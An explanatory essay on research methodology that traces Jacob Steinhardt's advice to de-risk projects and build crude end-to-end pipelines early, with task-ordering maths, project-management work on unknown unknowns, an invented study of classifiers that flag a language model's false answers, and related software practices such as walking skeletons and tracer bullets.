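# Building a Rough End-to-End Version of a Research Project Early

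## What the advice says and which problem it addresses

Building a rough end-to-end version early is advice about running a research project, and it circulates mostly among people who work in machine learning. Most projects have a pipeline, the chain of steps from raw inputs to a final result. The advice is to begin with a crude pipeline, a rough version of every step, joined so that a result comes out at the end, and to improve individual steps only afterwards. One pass through the whole chain is an end-to-end run. The usual justification is that the obstacles that make projects fail are often ones nobody listed, and that an early end-to-end run is a low-effort way to find them.

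The advice is usually attributed to Jacob Steinhardt, an associate professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He also founded and runs Transluce, a non-profit research lab, according to the homepage text in *Lessons from Jacob Steinhardt*, a collection of his remarks. The advice comes from his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, which he posted on his website on 28 December 2018, according to Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography.

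### The failure behind the essay

Steinhardt begins with his own past mistake of working through the parts of a project from easiest to hardest. When he reached the hard part, he would "encounter a fundamental obstacle that required scrapping the entire plan". For instance, he might struggle to make an algorithm statistically consistent (roughly, to guarantee that its estimates approach the truth as data accumulate), then realize that it was too inflexible for any realistic use.

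He lost more than the time he spent on the part that failed. Usually he couldn't swap in a different hard part and keep the easy work. He had to rethink the whole structure, and because he had made the finished pieces for the old plan, they lost their value too.

Steinhardt calls doing the easiest parts first psychologically tempting, because people start with what they know how to do and it feels like a warm-up. A commenter under a link post about the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum says that even smart people avoid, often without noticing, the part of a project that could tell them they are doing the wrong thing. Miranda (2026) partly blames published papers, which read as though someone had an idea, built it and wrote it up. A newcomer who takes that story literally treats a research goal like a homework set and splits it into parts to complete. But nobody has checked that each part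 of a research plan has a solution, as whoever sets homework normally has.

Doing the hardest tasks first instead of the easiest only partly solves the problem, since a task can feel hard because it is likely to fail or just because it is long. Steinhardt's ordering rule separates the two.

Reporting only on his own work, he says he made little research progress for over a year before he adopted his approach, and afterwards completed one project every four months on average. He adds that other changes contributed, but he still expects the ideas to at least double the productivity of a reader who does not already work in a similar way.

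Some of those other changes may have been changes of research topic. In a 2021 interview on Imbue's podcast, *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, Steinhardt recalls that his first topic in graduate school was "very poorly chosen" for its time. He recalls then thinking for a while about how to specify formally what software should do, without making much progress. His work in his last two years there, on systems that hold up against corrupted data and hostile inputs, was most of what got him an academic job. He does not say in the interview which of these periods included the stalled year, or whether his working method changed along with the topic.

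### Reducing uncertainty as fast as possible

Instead of starting with the easiest tasks, Steinhardt recommends that researchers "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". Steinhardt treats research as a series of rounds. In each round, the researcher takes an action, such as running an experiment, attempting a proof or reading through a sample of data, and gets information from it. The word "stochastic", or random, in the title refers to the fact that researchers can't know beforehand what an action will reveal, and can't always know how long it will take.

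According to the machine-written abstract in Stafforini's bibliography, the player wants to raise the probability of eventual success and cut the expected time spent. These goals conflict because a researcher who never gives up will solve every solvable problem but may lose years on unsolvable ones. Quitting at the first bad sign saves time but means abandoning some projects that would have worked.

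Steinhardt describes two modes of work that follow from this. In de-risking mode, the researcher tries to find out as quickly as possible whether the problem is infeasible. In execution mode, the researcher assumes it is feasible and tries to finish quickly. De-risking a step means finding out with little effort whether it can be done before doing it in full. Steinhardt's basic pattern is to de-risk every component as far as possible and then execute.

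Steinhardt's example is a project that needs a large dataset and a model trained on it. Setting up the dataset is hard work because someone has to find disk space, parse the files and merge in other sources. This step also seems to have to come first, because the model cannot train without data. Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples, looking at several by hand and computing some summary statistics. This completes neither step, but it can remove much of the doubt about whether the dataset is suitable.

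Learning to see an afternoon that rules out an idea as well spent is probably harder than learning the technique. Steinhardt says he tries harder and earlier than other people he knows to show that his own ideas cannot work, because he once spent months on different approaches to a problem before seeing that they were all failing for the same reason. He had the data to see this within a couple of weeks. He also wants a solid argument that an approach is doomed before he gives it up, and does not think that feeling less motivated after a few failed attempts is enough.

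He also admits that real projects are vaguer than the game. The question is more often how interesting a problem the researcher can solve in some area than whether one fixed problem is solvable. He doubts that this difference changes much.

### Known risks and unknown unknowns

To de-risk a project's components, a researcher needs to know what they are and how each might fail. Known risks are possible failures that the researcher has listed and can test for, while unknown unknowns are obstacles the researcher has not thought of.

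Project management scholars have worked on this distinction for longer than machine learning researchers have. *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (Pich, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) models a project as a payoff that depends on the state of the world and the team's sequence of actions. A causal map links actions to their effects on the world. If the team has adequate information, it can work out the best sequence in advance and carry it out, a strategy the paper calls instructionism and finds at the root of classic project management. But the team may know the map only in part, and the paper describes two other strategies: learning, in which the team changes its plan as information arrives, and selectionism, in which it tries several approaches in parallel and keeps the best.

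Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, define unforeseeable uncertainty more exactly, as "the inability to recognize the relevant influence variables and their functional relationships". They distinguish it from complexity, where there are so many variables, and they interact so much, that the best action is hard to assess beforehand. Under their definition, a team can be surprised because it missed a variable or because it knew all the variables but missed a connection between two of them.

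*Managing Project Uncertainty*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives examples of both kinds of uncertainty in its notes. It lists the airline Crossair's introduction of a satellite navigation system as an example of foreseen uncertainty, and Cargolifter, a German venture to build giant freight airships, as an example of unforeseen uncertainty.

A list of risks cannot contain an unknown unknown, because anyone who lists an obstacle has already thought of it. The researcher can still add a line for "something else" and give it a probability. Steinhardt in effect does this when he compares a long but familiar calculation with a short task of a kind he has never done. He rates the new task as more likely to fail because an "unforeseen difficulty" may turn up.

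The extra line improves the estimate but doesn't show the researcher what to test. Suppose a project has five listed risks, each with an independent 10% chance of sinking it. The list alone implies a 59% chance of success (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). Adding a 30% chance of something unlisted lowers that to 41%. If the researcher tests all five listed risks and clears every one, the list alone implies certain success, but the real chance is 70%. The researcher can't reduce the remaining risk by testing, because nobody can design an experiment to check for "something else". Loch, De Meyer and Pich make roughly this complaint in their book *Managing the Unknown* (2006), where they argue that unforeseeable factors make traditional planning and risk management insufficient for novel projects.

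However, some unknown unknowns can be found. i2Insights' *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects* (2019), which draws on work by Browning and Ramasesh, traces some of them to unforeseen interactions among known elements, such as the components of a product or the parts of a software system. A deliberate search can turn some of these into known unknowns. For a research project, this is the most useful observation in the management literature because it shows researchers where to look. Every step may be on the list and pass its own test, while the obstacle lies in how two of them interact.

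Steinhardt told a story of this kind in the Imbue interview, although he was explaining how he got into robotics and drew no lesson about planning from it. As a student he entered a competition to build an autonomous robot that picks up balls and puts them in bins. His team chose giant wheels so that the robot could roll over obstacles. Giant wheels have a poor torque ratio, and a little friction was enough to stop the robot. The team had thought about obstacles, but the problem came from combining the wheels with the force available to turn them, at what he calls "a much lower level" than the difficulties one would expect in such a contest.

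Other unlisted obstacles occur within a single step. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, describes one in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (2023). He joined a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to represent the uncertainty in their predictions, and the project failed after several months. An engineer at the same centre later found that many such algorithms, including the one the project used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. A small test of that step would have caught the fault, but Chan had trusted the published results too much to run one.

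### What Steinhardt wrote and what others drew from it

The slogan about going end-to-end quickly is an interpretation of Steinhardt's views. Neither "end-to-end" nor "unknown unknowns" appears in his essay, and no known talk, post or course page of his contains that advice.

This is a fair reading, supported mainly by a passage about prototypes with faked parts. Steinhardt imagines a system of three components that interact in complicated ways, one of them difficult to build. He suggests a prototype in which a "cheating" version stands in for the difficult component, for example by looking up the answers in the test data. The whole system can then run long before that component is built, so the prototype is effectively a crude pipeline. But if the main doubt is whether one particular component can work at all, he says the researcher may do better to build that one honestly and cheat on everything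 else.

The stated reason for the slogan has less support. Steinhardt's basic pattern goes component by component, and he mentions unforeseen difficulties only in passing. He does observe that steps usually depend on one another, but his conclusion partly discourages joining up rough parts. He writes that if any of three parts of an experimental setup is wrong, the method just won't work, and that he gets no signal until he has several things right at once.

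Other researchers who recommend the essay mostly draw a lesson about speed from it. Ethan Perez, in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), quotes the principle and explains it as de-risking ideas in the quickest way possible. He notes that a single message to a chat model can sometimes answer a question that a researcher might otherwise have used a large training run to answer. Chan recommends exposing as many of a project's points of failure as possible, as soon as possible. He says he is often already aware of many of them, so his advice is largely about known risks. He also suggests replacing difficult components with cheating ones. He recommends reproducing unfamiliar algorithms independently before combining many of them, because errors in understanding pile up, though that concern could also seem to support combining them early.

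The advice to run the whole chain early combines two ideas from different sources. The cheating prototype comes from Steinhardt. The research on project management gives the fullest account of the other idea, the concern with obstacles that nobody has listed.

### An example to work with

An invented study will make the rest easier to follow. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one piece after another, and while it does so it computes large arrays of numbers, its internal activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a classifier, a small program that sorts things into classes, can read that activity and flag the answers that are false. If it can, people could catch some of the model's errors without looking up the facts. The study has five steps:

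1. Write questions that have definite right answers.
2. Collect true and false answers to them from the model, and label each one.
3. Record the model's internal activity as it gives each answer.
4. Train the classifier to tell true answers from false ones by the activity alone.
5. Test the classifier on kinds of question that it did not meet in training.

The researcher would naturally do the easiest steps first here, because they are also the early ones. The researcher could spend a month on several thousand careful questions about geography, history and chemistry, and another few weeks on labels and tidy recording code, before reaching the fifth and last step, which answers the research question.

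A sensible list of known risks would include that the model's activity may hold no usable trace of whether an answer is true, and that the classifier may work on geography but fail on chemistry. The researcher can plan a test for either. But the list might well omit the more mundane risk that the questions are a little too easy. Even if the questions are clear and accurate and the code that collects the answers works, a model that gets nearly all of them right will produce hardly any false answers to train the classifier on.

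## Testing the riskiest step first

When a project has several known risks, it is better to start with tasks that are likely to fail and leave long tasks until late, since an earlier failure may make them unnecessary. Ordering tasks by difficulty, whether easiest or hardest first, is unreliable because difficulty reflects both how likely a task is to fail and how long it takes.

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt compares a familiar calculation that takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success with an unfamiliar task that takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. A researcher who starts with the calculation can expect to spend 13.8 hours in total (12, plus 2 more in the 90% of cases where the calculation works). Starting with the unfamiliar task reduces the expected total to 9.8 hours (2, plus 65% of 12).

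### When a failure comes to light

The choice is less obvious when the task more likely to fail also takes longer. In another of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance.

Suppose the researcher can tell whether a task has failed only at the end of it. Doing the easy task first saves an average of 24 minutes, because it has a 10% chance of failing and making the 240-minute hard task unnecessary. Doing the hard task first saves an average of 18 minutes, because it has a 60% chance of failing and making the 30-minute easy task unnecessary. The easy task should therefore go first, for an expected total of 246 minutes rather than 252. Steinhardt notes that the hard task should go first if it takes only 2 hours, or if the easy task has a 95% chance of success.

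The order also flips if failures can show up partway through. Steinhardt's alternative method assumes that failures come to light at a constant rate λ per minute of work. A task that takes t minutes then succeeds with probability p = e^(−λt), so λ = −ln(p)/t. The rate is about 0.0035 for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard task should go first.

Steinhardt's two methods follow the same rule, which is to start with the task that has the highest ratio of failure probability to expected time. The expected time is the task's full length if failure shows only at the end. It is shorter if failure can show at any moment, because the researcher stops as soon as the task fails. In that case, the failure probability, 1 − p, equals λ times the expected number of minutes worked, so the ratio is again λ.

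| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 10% | 60% |
| Expected minutes, if failure shows only at the end | 30 | 240 |
| Failure probability per expected minute | 0.0033 | 0.0025 |
| Expected minutes, if failure can show at any moment | 28.5 | 157 |
| Failure probability per expected minute | 0.0035 | 0.0038 |

Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice. That matters little for choosing the order here, because the better order saves at most six minutes. But with the better order, the expected total is 246 minutes if failures show only at the end and about 169 if they can show at any moment. With two tasks like these, a researcher therefore gains more from making failures visible early than from getting the order exactly right.

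### Sorting a longer list

Steinhardt warns that calculating the expected time saved becomes intractable for long lists, because K tasks can go in K! orders. Five tasks have 120 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. But the researcher doesn't need to check them all, even if failures show up only at the end.

Take any order and look at two neighbouring tasks, with expected times e₁ and e₂ and failure probabilities q₁ and q₂. Swapping them makes no difference to the tasks before them. It makes no difference to the tasks after them either, since the researcher reaches those only if both of the pair succeed. Only the expected time for the pair itself changes:

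- Task 1 first: e₁ + (1 − q₁)e₂
- Task 2 first: e₂ + (1 − q₂)e₁

Task 1 should go first if q₁e₂ is greater than q₂e₁, which is the same as q₁/e₁ being greater than q₂/e₂. If the tasks aren't sorted from highest ratio to lowest, at least two neighbouring tasks are in the wrong order, and swapping them shortens the expected time. Repeating these swaps eventually sorts the list, so no other order has a shorter expected time.

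Industrial engineers worked this out more than half a century before Steinhardt's essay. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, recounts that in 1959 Price described the problem of ordering inspection tests when an item has to pass all of them. Price, like Steinhardt, thought one had to evaluate every order. Mitten then proved that it was enough to divide each test's cost by its probability of rejecting the item and run the tests from the smallest ratio to the largest, which is the same rule with the fraction inverted.

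Grieshop also gives Miller's proof for army training in which recruits could repeat a subject they had failed. The proof again works by swapping neighbouring subjects, but Miller divided the probability of failing for good by the expected cost of all the attempts. The rule therefore also works for research tasks that allow several tries.

Lazorick and Minder (1964), in *A Least Cost Searching Sequence*, applied Mitten's result to a university library. They timed staff at Pennsylvania State University looking up books in five catalogues and lists before ordering them. Staff could stop once they found a book in one source, so the sources had to be ranked by the chance of success, rather than failure, per minute. Ranking them by speed alone or by likelihood of success alone did not give the best sequence. Lazorick and Minder estimated that the best sequence would allow 27% more searches a year.

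On their figures, though, starting with the quickest source takes only about a second longer per book than the best order, while starting with the one most likely to succeed takes 59% longer. The search times differed almost sixfold and the success probabilities less than threefold, so time mattered more. This should encourage researchers, who can usually estimate time better than risk. Steinhardt sorts probabilities into rough buckets, but says that with practice his time estimates are off by about 30% on average. If tasks differ much more in length than in riskiness, starting with the quickest may be good enough.

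### When the rule applies

The proof assumes that every step must succeed, that their outcomes are independent, and that the researcher can do them in any order. Lazorick and Minder admitted two months later, in their *Addendum and Erratum* (1964), that their sources were not independent, though they still expected the new order to save time. When outcomes are not independent, finding the best order is in general NP-complete, according to Ünlüyurt's review of two decades of work, *Sequential testing problem* (2025). This means that nobody knows a method that always finds the best order quickly for long lists, but one known method guarantees an expected cost of at most four times the lowest possible.

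The order is also hard to optimise when some tasks have to wait for others. Leus and De Reyck (2008), in *Ordonnancement de projets avec échec des activités* ("scheduling projects whose activities can fail"), study research and development projects that pay off only if every activity succeeds. For a real drug development project with an estimated 16.2% chance of success, they found that doing the activities one at a time had an expected value of about £10 million, compared with £16 million for the best schedule. Working one at a time avoids spending on later activities if an early one fails, but it delays the payoff if they all succeed. A researcher with a deadline may therefore be right to start two steps at once.

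Steinhardt expects sorting by failure rate to make work two to three times as efficient, but he offers no measurements. The wider literature doesn't supply them either, since Ünlüyurt finds that applied papers using real data are quite rare. The rule is mathematically sound where its assumptions hold, but nobody has shown how much time it saves researchers.

Researchers can rarely choose the order of steps in a pipeline freely. In the hypothetical study of false answers, the riskiest step may well be the last, testing the classifier on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but the researcher has to train the classifier first.

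### Learning about a task without finishing it

De-risking is a way around this constraint, because a researcher can often learn something about a late step before finishing the earlier ones.

This can save far more time than reordering. Suppose that in the example with the 4-hour task, a 20-minute check would reveal half of that task's failures and never give a false alarm. The check has a 30% chance of ending the project, or 0.015 per minute, which is several times the rate for either full task. If failures otherwise show only at the end, doing the check first cuts the expected total from 246 minutes to 192. That saves 54 minutes, compared with 6 from putting the two full tasks in the right order.

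For theoretical work, Steinhardt suggests running simulations to see whether a statement is true before trying to prove it. He also recommends looking for counterexamples to the intermediate claims a proof would rely on.

Some checks take about a minute. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether neural networks do better on new data when training leaves them in a broad valley of the loss, the measure of their error. The researcher plans to measure breadth with the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply a surface curves. Before computing it for a network, the researcher can try it on two simple bowls. For x² + y², the second derivatives in x and y are both 2, so the Hessian shows that the surface curves. For x⁴ + y⁴, they are 12x² and 12y², which are both zero at the bottom. The whole Hessian is zero there, as it would be on a flat plain, even though the surface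 rises in every direction. The researcher has a reason to find out whether real networks have valleys like this before spending months on the measure.

Quick checks can also make a workable approach look like a dead end. Steinhardt warns that when an experiment fails, the researcher may have tried only 0.1% of the possible ways to implement the idea. A quick check is therefore most useful if its failure would rule out every version of an approach.

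### Vectoring and the monkey

Michael Bernstein teaches a similar method in *Vectoring in Research*, a lecture for Stanford University's *CS 197* (2026). Vectoring means identifying the biggest source of risk in a project at the moment, and velocity means reducing that risk quickly. Students write down their untested hunches and risky decisions, place them on a grid by how important and how unknown they are, and pick the most critical one, which they should be able to resolve in about a week. They then rank the list again, because the result often raises new questions.

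Bernstein's one-week limit has much the same effect as dividing risk by time. If all the questions take about equally long to answer, the one most likely to make the project fail also has the highest ratio of risk to time.

A researcher who wants to answer a question within the week has to leave a lot out. Miranda's *Velocity in Research*, a later version of the course's slides, divides the work into a core, which the researcher must achieve to answer the question, and a periphery, which they can fake, assume or cut down for now.

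Miranda illustrates the choice of a first test with a 2023 paper he co-wrote about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. He and his co-authors suspected that the jumps came from how people measured the skills, and that the cause might be the scoring method, test sets that were too small, or too few model sizes on the graph. Adding model sizes would mean training large models for at least a million dollars each. Building larger test sets could mean hiring people to write and check questions, for instance in Persian. Testing the scoring method only required the team to change how it marked the answers, so it made sense to test that first.

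Some scoring methods can create a jump because they give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting five digits right jumps from 3% to 59%. The team also kept the rest of the project small. It chose modular arithmetic, for which it could generate as many problems as it liked, and used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's servers instead of running a model itself.

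Miranda's general rule is to start with the assumption that would make the whole project fail if it were wrong. Here he makes an exception, recommending "the biggest risk you can actually attack this week". The ratio rule needs no such exception, because it already allows a quick test of a smaller risk to come before a slower test of a bigger one. Miranda's account explains the method but is weak evidence that it works, because he is describing a paper that succeeded.

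Astro Teller makes this argument more bluntly in *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016). Teller heads X, the laboratory for speculative technology owned by Google's parent company. He imagines a team that must teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal, and says the team should spend no time on the pedestal. The pedestal is almost certain to work, so its failure probability per hour is close to zero even if the team can build it quickly. Teller thinks people start with it anyway because they want something to show when the boss asks for an update.

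His real example is Foghorn, a project at X to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Making the fuel was relatively straightforward, and the harder question was whether it could compete on price within five years. The team concentrated on that question and eventually ended the project.

"Monkey first" is good advice if the other steps are nearly certain to work, but it can be wrong if a quick step, such as Steinhardt's half-hour task, has a real chance of failing.

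Testing reveals risks but doesn't reduce them. Engineering skill can reduce the risk that the code fails, which lets a researcher try a main idea that is less likely to be right. Suppose a researcher will accept even odds of success for a whole project. If there is a 30% chance that the code will never work, the main idea needs at least a 71% chance of being right. A better engineer, who is 98% sure of getting the code to work, can try an idea with a 51% chance.

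### Only the risks on the list

All these methods rank risks that somebody has already thought of, and people may not be able to rank even those reliably. Andy Matuschak, in *Michael Bernstein*, his notes on the vectoring lecture, doubts that people can identify the most important uncertainty. He says that he often can't know, and that he is fooling himself when he tries to chart things out with any certainty. He still favours short cycles of asking and answering questions. Unknown unknowns are a harder problem because nobody can rank a risk they haven't thought of.

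In the invented study, the researcher might begin with the risk that the model's activity contains no usable information about whether an answer is true. A quick test would be to write fifty true and fifty false statements by hand, feed them to the model and see whether a simple classifier can separate them using the activity alone. This might take a day and could save months. But the test could succeed even if the real questions were too easy for the model to give enough wrong answers to study, because the researcher wrote the false statements by hand.

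## Building the crude pipeline and what it reveals

A crude pipeline would catch questions that are too easy, because the model has to answer them. It includes every step of the study, each in a version that takes hours or days instead of weeks. A workable procedure combines several authors' advice:

1. Write down the final figure or claim, with invented numbers if necessary.
2. List every step between the raw inputs and that figure.
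3. Make the cheapest version of each step that still passes the right kind of output to the next.
4. Run a small sample through all of them.
5. Look at what comes out of every step, including the ones in the middle.
6. Improve the step that most limits the final result, then run everything again.

In the study of false answers, the final figure might be a bar chart of the classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question. While sketching it, which takes ten minutes, the researcher realizes that a single bar at 80% would mean little, adds a second bar for a simpler method, and notices that the plan doesn't include one.

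### Cheap versions of a step

A stand-in is an easy-to-build replacement for a step that lets the rest of the pipeline run, like the "cheating" component in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. The system's score with a cheating stand-in is the best it could reach if the difficult step worked perfectly.

Suppose a program answers questions by finding the right document and then reading it, and the search is hard to build. The test set records which document holds each answer, so a stand-in for the search can look it up. If the program then answers 62% of the questions correctly, a better search is unlikely to raise the score much. Now suppose the program gets 58% with an ordinary keyword search, which takes an hour to set up. This score is a baseline, the result of a simple or off-the-shelf method. A perfect search would add only 4 points, and the program gets 38% of the questions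 wrong even when given the right document, so the researcher should work on the reading. Steinhardt also uses baselines as a sanity check, because complicated methods often do worse than simple ones.

If a fast method is hard to write and a slow one is easy, Steinhardt starts with the slow one, which he calls brute force. The slow version lets the rest of the system run, and the researcher can later check the fast version by comparing their outputs. This works as long as the slow version doesn't hold up the prototype. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), a guide by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, describes the same habit on a smaller scale. Karpathy first writes code that handles items one at a time, then speeds it up loop by loop, checking that the result stays the same.

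Data can be crude too. Using Steinhardt's few thousand examples in place of a full dataset also helps when the first dataset turns out to be unsuitable. The researcher may have to reject four datasets before concluding that no suitable one exists, which is much quicker with samples.

Lawrence Chan's example in *Touch reality as soon as possible* is a study of debate, in which language models argue with each other under set rules. He suggests having people play the models at first, which "probably provides a weak upper bound" on how well the technique can work. A researcher who plans to train a model to debate can also start with an existing model and a well-written prompt as a baseline. Chan wrote this when ChatGPT was about a month old. Human debaters give an upper bound only if they are better than the models they replace, and a researcher today would have to check that they still are.

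Steinhardt warns against cheating on the main uncertainty. In the invented study, that uncertainty is whether a classifier can read truth from the model's activity, so the researcher has to record real activity and train a real classifier. The questions, labels and storage can all be rough. A stand-in classifier that looked up the right answers would fill in the chart with a perfect score without helping to answer the research question.

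Every stand-in also hides the faults of the step it replaces, as the handwritten statements did when they stood in for the model's own answers. It helps to keep a list of stand-ins and swap them for the real steps one at a time.

Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* gives an order in which to try methods of getting a language model to do something. The first step is to send 10 to 100 messages in a chat window. The next step is to put 1 to 10 handpicked examples in the prompt, and the third is to add as many labelled examples as are useful or will fit. The fourth is best-of-N sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the one that a scoring program rates highest. The fifth is training the model on examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high score, is generally the last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code.

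Best-of-N sampling also previews reinforcement learning. It shows what high-scoring answers look like before any training, so a researcher can see in an afternoon whether the score rewards the wrong thing. Models have improved a great deal since Perez's 2024 list, so researchers can probably settle more questions now with the low-effort attempts at the start of it.

### Fifty questions

The invented study can now run from end to end. All its numbers are made up. The researcher writes 30 questions about geography and history for training and 20 about chemistry for the final test, labels the answers by hand, and records activity from only one of the model's layers.

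On the first run, the model gets 47 of the 50 questions right, which leaves three false answers, too few to train a classifier. The list of risks didn't include this problem, but the researcher finds it on the first day and fixes it by spending an afternoon writing harder questions.

The second run produces 27 true answers and 23 false ones. The classifier trains on the geography and history answers, then sorts 16 of the 20 chemistry answers correctly. That result looks good, since 11 of the 20 are false and calling every answer false would have scored only 11.

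The researcher then reads the answers and finds that the true ones, mostly just a name or number, average 6 words, while the false ones ramble and average 17. So the researcher tries a baseline that ignores the model's activity and labels an answer false if it is longer than ten words, a limit chosen from the training answers. This baseline also gets 16 out of 20 right.

With only 20 test answers, a score of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so the two methods could differ a lot despite their matching scores. The match therefore doesn't prove that the classifier works by detecting length, but the researcher can't claim that it detects falsehood until they rule out length. One remedy is to have the model answer every question with a single name or number and run everything again, which takes about a day. If the researcher had found the problem only after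 running several thousand questions, they would have had to collect and record all the answers a second time.

Testing each step separately would probably have missed this, because the questions are clear, the labels are correct, the recordings are accurate, and the classifier learns. The fault comes from the combination of how the model words its answers in the second step and what the classifier can detect in the fourth.

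If the classifier had failed on chemistry, the researcher could have trained it on some of the chemistry answers to estimate the best performance to expect. If it still failed, the likely cause would be the activity, the labels or the small sample. Success would suggest that the difficulty lay in moving from one subject to another.

### Faults that end-to-end runs expose

Some of the faults come from steps nobody planned. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, warns that teams will have many more infrastructure problems than they expect. Even for the simplest model, they have to decide how examples reach the learning program, what counts as good or bad, and how the model fits into the product. In the invented study, somebody has to decide whether a half-right answer is false. Karpathy suggests labelling test data twice and scoring one set of labels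 against the other. If two people agree on only 90% of the answers, the researcher can't trust a classifier's score much above 90%.

Other faults arise where one step passes its output to the next. Zinkevich describes a Google Plus pipeline that dropped older posts because it was meant to rank fresh ones. Engineers copied it for another feature in which older posts still mattered, and the copy also dropped them.

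The measure itself may be wrong, as it was with the long answers. Karpathy gives the example of a model that should predict the next item in a sequence but receives that item in its input because of an off-by-one error.

A small run also shows roughly how long the full run will take. If 50 questions take 10 minutes, 5,000 will take nearly 17 hours. That slightly exceeds Perez's limit of about 16 hours for experiments he runs often, which lets him start one in the evening and read the result in the morning.

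The hardest faults to find are in parts that work separately but fail together. In machine learning, these faults may not even stop the pipeline. Karpathy describes a researcher who adds mirror images of the training pictures but forgets to flip the labels to match. The network can still do fairly well because it can learn to recognise a mirrored picture and flip its own prediction. The score is then a little lower than it should be, with no indication of the cause.

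A plausible final number is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline works. Karpathy looks at the data immediately before it enters the network, which he says has saved him more times than he can count. He sets all the inputs to zero and checks that the score gets worse. He also trains the network on as few as two examples, and if it can't memorise them, there is a bug. In the invented study, zeroing the recorded activity should lower the classifier's accuracy to chance. If it still scored well, its answers would be coming from something other than the recorded activity.

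A crude pipeline should be small and simple, and each part of it should be correct. Karpathy warns that a "fast and furious" approach to training networks "only leads to suffering", which is a fair objection to careless pipelines, but he still builds a crude one himself. After studying the data, he sets up a full training and evaluation skeleton around a model too simple to get wrong, then adds one complication at a time.

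This also partly addresses Steinhardt's complaint that he gets no signal until several parts are right at once. He imagines three steps with ten possible approaches each. If the steps depend on one another, there are 1,000 combinations to try, but if the researcher can solve each step separately, there are only 30 attempts. Reliable stand-ins for two of the steps let the researcher test the ten approaches to the third in isolation. This saves work only if an approach that works with the stand-ins also works with the finished parts.

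Whether a fault gets noticed also depends on who is looking. Chan finds it much harder than other people do to think of obvious tests for his own ideas. Perez asks the people he supervises to book an unstructured conversation every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss, partly to catch unknown unknowns. Rough output from every step gives a colleague something specific to question.

### When the run pays for itself

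Let q be the chance that the project has a fatal fault nobody has listed, and d the chance that a crude run would show it. Let S be the number of weeks the researcher saves by finding out then, and c the number of weeks the run costs. The run saves q × d × S weeks on average, so it is worth building first when

q × d × S > c

In an invented example, a project has a 30% chance of a hidden fault. A rough run takes 2 weeks and has a 60% chance of revealing the fault if it exists, which would save 16 weeks. The expected saving is 0.3 × 0.6 × 16 = 2.88 weeks, or 0.88 weeks after subtracting the 2 weeks for the run. That is only four to five working days. If the chance of a hidden fault were below about 21%, the run would lose time on average.

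The formula also shows why the run should come early. Halfway through the project, finding the fault would save only 8 weeks, so the expected saving falls to 1.44 weeks, which is less time than the run takes.

Nobody can calculate q directly, but a researcher can roughly estimate it by counting how many of their last ten projects failed for a reason that wasn't on the list. The time the crude version takes is easier to change. If an AI coding agent writes most of it and the run takes half a week, the net saving rises from 0.88 weeks to 2.38. It also rises if the researcher can keep some of the code.

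The rule is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts only fatal faults. The long answers wouldn't have ended the invented study, but finding them late would have delayed it by weeks.

### Similar practices and what happens to the code

Software engineers have several names for building a thin version of everything first. One is "walking skeleton", which the software consultant Alistair Cockburn coined in the 1990s, according to the newsletter article *Walking Skeleton*. Santos's *The Walking Skeleton* quotes his definition of it as a "tiny implementation of the system" that does one small job from end to end. The skeleton should link the main components, though the final architecture can come later. For example, the program might only display a greeting, as long as the greeting passes through every main component.

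Building a rough end-to-end version early helps in software for much the same reason as in research. UNC's *Assignment 8*, from a software engineering course, warns students that if they divide up the work and join the parts only at the end, they won't discover misunderstandings until then. By that time, both sides of a misunderstanding may have written a lot of code, and neither wants to undo it.

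Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas, who wrote *The Pragmatic Programmer*, call their version of this approach tracer bullets, after the glowing rounds that show a gunner where the shots are landing. In *Tracer Bullets and Prototypes*, an interview with Venners (2003), Hunt describes a first program that may do no more than carry the value of one checkbox from the screen to the database. The team then adds one feature at a time and makes corrections as it goes. It also shows the program to users early, because seeing a first version often changes what they want. Hunt accepts that when the requirements are known and won't change, as with software for the space shuttle, specifying everything beforehand is probably cheapest.

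Hunt and Thomas distinguish a rough end-to-end version from a prototype, which investigates one aspect of a system and is then thrown away. If a database has never handled more than 5,000 transactions an hour and the new system needs 10,000, a rough script can test whether that is possible. A spike is much the same. Shore and Warden (2021), in *Spike Solutions*, define it as a small coding experiment that answers a technical question, usually in less than a day, and say that people often confuse it with a walking skeleton.

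| Practice | What it tests | What happens to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's skeleton | Whether data, training and scoring work together with a simple model | Kept, with better models added |
| Zinkevich's first pipeline | Whether data reach the model and its output reaches the product | Kept |
| Walking skeleton | Whether the main components connect | Kept and extended |
| Tracer bullets | Whether the components connect and users want the result | Kept and adjusted |
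| Spike | One technical question | Thrown away |
| Brooks's pilot system | A whole new design | Thrown away |

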